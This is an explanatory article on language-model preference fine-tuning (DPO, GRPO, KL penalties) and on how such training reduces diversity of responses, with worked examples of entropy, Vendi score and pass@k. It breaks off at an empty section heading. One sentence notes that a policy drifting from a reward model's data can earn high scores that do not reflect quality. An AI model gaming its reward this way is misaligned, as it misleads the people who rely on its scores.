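# Exploration in language model fine-tuning: why DPO and related methods reduce diversity, and whether history aggregation prevents it

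## How language models are fine-tuned on preferences and rewards

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict text piece by piece. Developers then fine-tune it, which means they train it further, on much less data, so that it follows instructions and answers questions well. In the last part of fine-tuning, the model learns from judgements of whole answers. Either someone compares two answers and picks the better one, or a rule or scoring model gives each answer a number, called the reward. This makes answers better on average, but it also tends to make the answers to any one prompt more alike. Researchers call severe cases diversity collapse. HAEPO, a method from August 2025, is one of several that try to prevent it by changing the training formulas.

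*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which texts went into a model's training, lists three methods commonly used in this later stage: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers; Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers; and reinforcement learning, for which Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is widely used. DPO dates from 2023 and GRPO from 2024. Many later methods build on them, and developers still use both.

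### The policy and its log-likelihoods

In reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards, a policy is whatever picks the actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a policy. An action is the choice of the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The situation in which the model chooses is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. The choice of token is the only source of randomness, because the next situation is just the old text with that token added. The reward usually arrives only when the response is complete.

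One whole response is therefore one trajectory, a complete sequence of choices, and the model assigns a probability to every possible trajectory. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, that probability is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. "Policy" will mean this distribution over whole responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, the sequence log-likelihood:

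$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the prompt asks what colour the sky is, and the response has three tokens, "Usually", "blue" and a marker that ends the response. If the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each conditional on the tokens before it, the whole response has probability 0.36. The sequence log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02 (natural logarithms throughout). Every extra token adds zero or a negative number, so long responses have very low log-likelihoods even when the model gives each token a high probability. A 500-token response with probability 0.9 at every token has a log-likelihood of about −53, or a probability of roughly $10^{-23}$.

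### Reward minus a penalty

The reward $r(x,y)$ may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on human comparisons to score responses, or from another language model that acts as a judge. In mathematics and code, it is often a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the final answer or running tests.

Training on the reward alone would let the policy move anywhere that scores well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that usually dates from the end of supervised fine-tuning:

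$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The objective also averages over prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

One can estimate the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model by sampling responses from the policy, computing each response's log-likelihood under both models, and averaging the policy's value minus the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

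*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that drifts far from that data can get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its responses. The penalty is also meant to preserve the diversity of responses, though this second purpose is contested.

The objective has an exact solution. Define

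$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In words: take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. To see that this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective, which then becomes

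$$-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is at its largest, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

As an example, a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the first response probability 0.36 and the second 0.64. With $\beta = 0.5$, the second response's probability rises to 0.83.

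In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula from a constrained problem. They minimize the policy's KL divergence from the reference while requiring an expected reward of at least $R$. The solution is again the reference probability times an exponential of the reward, with a multiplier $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty therefore gives the same family of policies as minimizing KL divergence for a given reward.

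The formula for the optimum does not directly give a trained model. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for real text, and the network may not be able to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. DPO and policy-gradient methods are two ways to train a model without computing $Z(x)$.

### From preferences to the DPO loss

DPO starts from comparisons. Each item in its data is a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). To connect such choices with rewards, it needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

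$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88 per cent chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change these probabilities.

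The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model:

1. Take the logarithm of the formula for the optimum: $\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$.
2. Solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \dfrac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
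3. Subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, and with it goes the sum that nobody could compute.
4. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of the human choice now contains only the optimal policy and the reference policy.
5. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ ($\theta$ stands for the network's weights), and choose the weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

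The last step gives the DPO loss, which training minimises. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far its log-likelihood under the policy stands above its log-likelihood under the reference. Averaged over the pairs in the data, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)] \big) \Big].$$

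The DPO loss for each preference pair depends on four log-likelihoods, those of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference model. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that after some updates the chosen response has gained 2 in log-likelihood and the rejected one has lost 1. The log-ratios then differ by 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.55$, where $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$.

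Each update raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its size depends on how the policy's implied rewards (the $\beta$-scaled log-ratios) rank the pair. The weight is near 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implied reward than the chosen one, and near 0 when it has a much lower one. Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as essential. A simpler baseline that raised and lowered the same likelihoods without the weighting produced summaries that repeated the word "when" over and over.

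In the objective, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the loss, it determines how far apart the two responses' log-ratios must be to fit a given preference. If people prefer one response 73 per cent of the time, the fitted gap between the log-ratios is 10 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 2 when $\beta = 0.5$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore pushes the model more strongly away from the reference.

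Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The 0.1 setting is still common, and *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses it. Pan and colleagues used 0.01 for their offline baseline. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini through the company's DPO service, tried values from 2 down to 0.05. It reports the reciprocals, however, so a larger "β" in its charts means stronger pressure, the reverse of the usual convention.

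### Policy gradients and GRPO

The other route leaves the optimum alone and climbs towards higher reward in small steps. The policy answers a prompt, something scores the answer, and an update makes the answer more or less probable according to its score. On average the basic policy-gradient update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

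Here $J$ is the expected reward and $b(x)$ is a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average reward on this prompt. The difference $r - b$ is the advantage. The update makes responses that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. For example, if two responses have rewards of 0.8 and 0.9, a baseline of 0.85 lowers the probability of the first and raises that of the second, whereas without a baseline both would be pushed up. Subtracting $b$ doesn't change the average update, because the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero over the policy's own samples, but it makes the estimate from a limited number of samples much less noisy.

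Methods differ mostly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, trains a second network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the language model. PPO is better known for clipping, which it applies as it reuses each batch of samples for several updates. For every action, PPO tracks the ratio between the action's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no gain. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) preferred a band of 0.8 to 1.2 in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, where they tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In a language model the actions are tokens, so each token has its own ratio.

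GRPO keeps the clipping and drops the second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced it, samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the same prompt (the subscript now numbers whole responses), scores each of them, and uses the group as its own yardstick:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a mathematics problem, and two earn reward 1 for a correct answer while six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards don't change the policy. In the basic version, every token of a response receives the same advantage, whether or not it affected the result.

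When each batch serves for a single update, as it did in *DeepSeekMath*'s own run, clipping plays no part. Let $q_{i,t}$ be the reference policy's probability for token $t$ of response $i$, divided by the current policy's probability for the same token. Response $i$ then contributes

$$g_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \big[ \hat{A}_i + \beta\,(q_{i,t} - 1) \big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

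and the GRPO gradient is the average of $g_i$ over the group and over prompts.

The term with $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty. When the policy gives a sampled token less probability than the reference does, the term is positive and raises that probability; when the policy gives it more, the term lowers it. PPO-style training subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the loss. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of each response, while DPO uses the plain sum of log-probabilities. Researchers have since altered nearly every part of the formula. Dr. GRPO, one of the many variants in Yang and colleagues' survey, changes the normalisation on the ground that the original introduces length and difficulty biases.

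*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses and a KL weight of 0.04. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on the harder MATH benchmark. Recent runs often use smaller groups. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* samples 16 responses per prompt, and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) samples 8 with a KL weight of zero. At zero weight, the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer describes the training target, because it divides by $\beta$. According to Yang and colleagues, methods of this family, which don't use a second network for the baseline, are now the default for reinforcement learning on language models.

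### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

DPO and GRPO also differ in where their responses come from. In the original DPO recipe, developers sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, collect preferences once, and train offline on that fixed set. Often they skip the sampling and use a public dataset. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations whose responses came from a different, unidentified model. GRPO and PPO are on-policy, which means that the current policy generates the responses, these are scored, and after a few updates the policy generates new ones.

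Only on-policy training can discover good responses that are missing from the dataset. Suppose both responses to a geometry problem in the dataset use coordinates, but a short symmetry argument would also work. Offline training may change the probability of the symmetry argument, because all responses share the same network weights, but it has no label showing whether the argument is good. If an on-policy run samples the argument even once, the checker marks it correct. The argument then gets a positive advantage, provided that some other response in its group failed, and becomes more likely in the next round.

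*DeepSeekMath* tested how much the source of the data matters by training two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, both only on responses that reached the correct answer. One version used responses sampled from the initial model, and the other used responses sampled from the current model as training progressed. They performed about equally early on, when the current model had barely changed, but the version with fresh samples did clearly better later. This result comes from one small model on two mathematics benchmarks, but larger comparisons have found a similar pattern. A survey by Yang and colleagues cites work by Lanchantin and colleagues that compared offline DPO, online GRPO and semi-online regimes in between, on tasks with and without checkable answers. The online and semi-online runs consistently beat the purely offline ones by a wide margin. The survey also cites Tian and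 colleagues, who found that offline DPO still brings real gains on reasoning benchmarks.

DPO is attractive because it takes less computation than PPO. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO generates no new answers during fine-tuning, as PPO must. But the DPO loss also works with new data. A developer can sample new pairs from the current policy every few hundred updates, have a reward model or a checker pick the winner, and continue training with the same loss. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore treat offline and online learning as two branches of DPO.

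## Exploration, diversity and entropy are different things

Sampling from the current policy can find a good response that the dataset lacks, but only if the policy sometimes produces that response. Exploration, diversity and entropy all describe how widely a policy searches, and they are easy to confuse. Researchers use entropy both to measure diversity and to encourage exploration, although high entropy guarantees neither.

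Exploration means trying responses whose value is not yet known, so that the model can learn from them. It is a property of a training run, because whether a response is new depends on what the model has already tried during that run. Diversity is how much a fixed model's responses to one prompt differ from each other. The amount of diversity depends on what one compares, since two proofs can use the same method but share almost no sentences.

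Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy and a prompt it is

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is the average sequence log-likelihood of the policy's own samples with the sign reversed. If four responses are equally probable, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If one of them has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.17. Papers usually report token entropy instead. This is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in sampled responses.

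### Historical and batch exploration

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "exploration" for a language model. Suppose that in each epoch (one pass through the training prompts) the policy answers a prompt $n$ times, and let $A_t$ be the set of distinct answers it gives in epoch $t$. Historical exploration makes the union $A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_T$ large, so that the run as a whole covers many answers. Batch exploration makes each $A_t$ large. Song and colleagues work on mathematics and compare only final answers, so different derivations of the same number count as one answer.

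They give a counterexample in each direction. A numerical version of each uses a prompt with eight possible answers and a policy that gives four samples per epoch.

- A rotating policy always gives four copies of whichever answer it has produced least often. After eight epochs it has tried all eight answers, yet every batch contains just one, and its entropy at any moment is zero.
- A repeating policy gives answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in every epoch. Each batch is as varied as four samples can be, and a policy spread evenly over those answers has an entropy of 1.39. It never tries answers 5 to 8.

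If the correct answer is number 7, the rotating policy finds it in the seventh epoch and the repeating policy never does. But a user who asks for four suggestions gets four from the repeating policy and only one from the rotating policy.

These are deliberately extreme cases, and Song and colleagues expect the two kinds of exploration to support each other in practice. But the rotating policy is plausible, because it is one way to maximise an exploration bonus (an extra reward for rare, new or uncertain responses) when the bonus depends on how often the run has seen an answer. In reinforcement learning theory, the goal of exploration is usually to find the single best action, and it is fine if the final policy always takes that action. Low diversity at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the run explored badly.

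"History" here means earlier epochs. HAEPO uses the word for the sequence of choices inside one response, which is a different matter.

### High entropy, same content

A policy can also have high entropy because it spreads its probability over many phrasings of one idea. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Adding the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, with an entropy of 0.33, which the paper calls semantic entropy. If the model split its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It's Paris", ordinary entropy would be 0.69 and semantic entropy would be zero.

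To estimate semantic entropy, they sample several answers and use a small classifier to group those that imply each other in the context of the question. They then sum the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups. When they labelled 300 generations by hand, the classifier was right for 92.7 per cent on one question set and 95.5 per cent on another. Those answers were short and factual. The test is harder to apply to long essays, because two essays will seldom imply each other completely.

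Token entropy can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy's first token picks one of four solution methods with equal probability, and the rest of its 400-token response is deterministic. Its token entropy is 1.39/400, or about 0.003 nats per token. Another policy always uses the same method but chooses with equal probability between two synonyms at every tenth token. Its token entropy is about 0.07, twenty times as high.

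Something like this happens in real training. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter model and found that token entropy collapsed while semantic entropy stayed high. Token entropy collapsed because most tokens are routine, and the model became nearly certain of them. Someone watching only token entropy would have concluded that exploration had stopped. *DyJR* (2026) also argues that token entropy can't distinguish a different line of reasoning from different vocabulary. Its experiment avoided the problem by teaching a model five labelled ways to turn a question into a database query, then counting the labels in the model's samples.

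Token entropy is still somewhat related to diversity. In a regression across tasks, prompts and models, *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that responses with more entropy per token also differed more in meaning, and that the slope was nearly three times as steep in fine-tuned models. This supports using token entropy as a rough signal of diversity when comparing base models with each other, or fine-tuned models with each other. But because the same entropy corresponds to different amounts of diversity before and after fine-tuning, a drop in token entropy is a poor estimate of how much diversity fine-tuning has removed.

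### Measures that compare the responses themselves

The other common measures need only a set of sampled responses. The oldest count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, and divide the number of different n-grams by the total. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" contain six two-word runs, five of them different, so the pair scores 0.83 even though both sentences mean the same thing. The ratio also tends to fall as responses get longer, because longer texts repeat more n-grams. A corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected by chance in a text of that length. It still counts paraphrases as diverse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports one model whose stories scored far higher than its base model's on the corrected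 n-gram measure but far lower on a measure of diversity in meaning.

Measures of diversity in meaning usually rely on an embedding model, which turns each response into a vector (a list of numbers) so that responses with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The most popular score is the average cosine distance over all pairs of responses, where the distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

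One trouble with an average over pairs is that it flattens out. If a large sample falls into $m$ equal groups that have nothing in common, the average distance is about $1 - 1/m$. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles when the number of groups doubles. Put the similarities between all pairs of $n$ responses in a matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. These are non-negative and sum to one, so they have an entropy, and the score is its exponential:

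$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score is the effective number of distinct responses. For $n$ responses, it is 1 if all are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. If two of three responses are identical and the third is entirely different, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. The score is below 2 because the two kinds of response are not equally frequent.

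In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures on collections in which they varied one thing at a time: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how far apart the categories were. Average pairwise distance did reasonably well on simulated vectors, but its correlation with the true ordering was about half as strong on Wikipedia sentences, and they advise against using it. Graph Entropy did best overall, followed by the Vendi score, though no measure was reliable in every respect and some results changed with the embedding model. The test used collections of 10,000 sentences, so it is only indirect evidence of how the measures would perform on sixteen long answers to one prompt.

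None of these scores accounts for quality, so a model that produces gibberish can do very well on them. Friedman and Dieng recommend using theirs alongside a separate measure of quality.

### Pass@k

Where a program can check answers, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a policy solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, then over $N$ problems

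$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - (1 - p_i)^k\big).$$

Suppose policy P solves each of two problems half the time, while policy Q always solves one and never solves the other. At $k = 1$ both score 0.5. At $k = 4$, P fails a given problem only if all four attempts fail, which has probability 0.0625, so it scores 0.94. Q scores 0.5 however many samples are drawn.

We have to estimate the $p_i$ from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw $n \ge k$ samples for each problem, count the $c$ correct ones and compute the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains at least one correct sample, $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With two correct answers out of eight and $k = 4$, this is 0.79. Putting the observed success rate of 0.25 into the formula above would give 0.68, and this method gives estimates that are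 too low on average.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token distribution when high and sharpens it when low. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 at $k = 1$ and 0.8 at $k = 100$. Comparing two models at a single temperature may therefore favour one of them.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses the term functional diversity for how quickly extra samples solve new problems, which is reflected in how pass@k rises with $k$. A flat curve can mean that a model lacks this diversity or that it solves every problem on the first attempt. The formula contains only success probabilities, so, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes, pass@k ignores differences among correct solutions. P would have the same pass@k even if all its correct solutions repeated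 one argument word for word.

At large $k$, a model can also score well by luck. Random guessing among four options has a pass@16 of 0.99, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k study. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows that luck can also raise scores on open-ended questions. On a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, an untrained base model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts per problem. The paper proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. P scores 1 at τ = 0.2 but 0 at τ = 0.8, while Q scores 0.5 at both, so anyone who needs a dependable answer from a single attempt would prefer Q.

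### Useful variety

People usually want diversity among responses that are correct or good, called useful variety here. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this by sampling $K$ responses, discarding those that fail a quality test, counting the different meanings among the rest, and dividing by $K$.

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem ten times. Four answers are correct and use three different methods, and the other six are wrong in six different ways. That makes nine distinct responses and a useful variety of 3/10. If all ten answers are correct after training and the three methods survive, the number of distinct responses falls from nine to three, but useful variety stays at 3/10. If only one method survives, useful variety falls to 1/10. Plain diversity measures fall in both cases, so they don't show whether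 the model lost only errors or correct methods too.

Karouzos and colleagues separate genuine narrowing from the removal of errors by measuring embedding distance over all responses and then over only the correct ones. Any loss of diversity that also appears among the correct responses is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

Any such definition depends heavily on how quality is tested. For programs, Shypula and colleagues require that the code run without errors and return a value on every test input, and they treat two programs as equivalent if their outputs always match. For stories, they use another language model to judge both quality and overlap, so the result depends partly on which model is the judge.

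Variety among wrong answers does matter in one situation, when the policy has never solved the problem. Losing this variety is harmless once the policy reliably produces the right answer, but if the policy settles on one wrong answer during training, exploration can end too early.

The value of variety depends on how the responses are used. Variety matters a great deal when a system samples repeatedly and keeps the best result. Chen and colleagues tested a code model that solved 37.7 per cent of problems with one sample and 77.5 per cent with a hundred, when unit tests were used to pick out a working program. Without tests or another good way to choose, much of that gain disappears. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, needs the wrong answers to differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting lowered accuracy on questions about popular misconceptions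 because the models had converged on the misconception.

More elaborate systems modify candidate solutions and select among them over many rounds. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vector Policy Optimization* that this kind of search needs candidates that are good at different parts of the task, such as programs that pass different test cases, and that differences in meaning alone are not enough.

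In creative work, users often want several ideas to choose from, so a model that returns the same story with new names is of little help. On contested questions, the concern is which views disappear. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures can't detect this, because a model's answers may be widely spread and still leave out a position that many people hold.

Variety also affects what a model can learn next. If all the responses in a GRPO group are identical, they earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrate a longer-term harm with a model that had to find paths through graphs with several valid routes, some short and easy. After self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes when shown a correct answer, the model was accurate on graphs like those in training but used few kinds of route. It failed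 completely on a harder set, where removed connections left fewer valid paths.

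## Why the training target favours a few answers

DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same optimal policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With the usual values of $\beta$, that policy puts nearly all its probability on a few answers, so even perfect optimisation with unlimited data would reduce variety.

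### The odds between two answers

Take two responses to the same prompt and divide the optimal probability of one by that of the other. Both contain the same $Z(x)$, which cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, then $\exp(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ equals the odds $p/(1-p)$. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference model's ratio of the probability of $y_1$ to that of $y_2$ by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$.

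Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B the same probability, and 60 per cent of people prefer A. The odds that a person prefers A are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's odds of giving A rather than B are $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$, so A gets about 98 per cent of their combined probability. With $\beta = 1$, the odds stay at 1.5 and A gets 60 per cent. If people are evenly split, the rewards are equal, and the two answers keep the ratio they had under the reference policy for every $\beta$.

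The table shows A's share for other votes and other values of $\beta$, again with equal reference probabilities.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same power law and say that $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage and three other policies get 20, 15 and 10 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference that gives all four equal probability, the optimal policy would recommend the minimum wage 99.996 per cent of the time. It also amplifies preferences on choices nobody cares much about.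 If people prefer one of two synonyms by 55 to 45, the optimal policy uses that word 88 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and practically always at 0.01.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes the reference policy as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this view, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 in the exponent amounts to counting the same evidence ten times.

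Even $\beta = 1$ reproduces people's preferences only if the reference is neutral between the answers. If the reference already gives A 60 per cent, the optimum gives it 69 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and 99 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this for a broad family of losses that includes DPO. Under mild assumptions, if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference was ideal. They also point out that, as $\beta$ goes to zero, a policy could end up at either the distribution of people's preferences or the single most popular answer. The formula above leads to the second.

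### Rewards from scoring models and checkers

The ratio holds for any reward, whether or not it comes from people's votes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue that diversity collapse is a natural consequence of solving the training problem correctly, which would mean that better optimisation can't fix it.

Reward models give continuous scores, so two good answers seldom tie. If the scores differ by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the higher-scoring answer becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. This ratio depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

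A checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so many answers tie. Suppose the reference solves a problem by algebra 9 per cent of the time and with a diagram 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. With a small $\beta$, the optimal policy uses algebra about 90 per cent of the time and the diagram about 10 per cent. Lowering $\beta$ further removes the remaining errors but leaves the ratio of algebra to diagram at 9 to 1. "Collapse" seems too strong a word here, since the diagram is ten times as common as it was in the reference. But if the reference made algebra a million times as likely as the diagram, the optimal policy would too, and the diagram would practically never appear.

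When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which answer is more likely after training. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7 per cent, while a rarer one had a reward of 1 and a probability of about 0.26 per cent. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at $\beta = 0.132$. In the simulation, the rarer answer overtook the common one between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. Some values of $\beta$ therefore keep both answers, so the paper's title overstates its result. But the right value depends on the pair of answers, and a training run normally uses one value for all pairs.

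They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several KL weights and random seeds, every run but one ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The target can explain only part of this. Because the rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio, with 1 ahead. The training process must have led some runs to settle on 2.

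### Reversing the divergence

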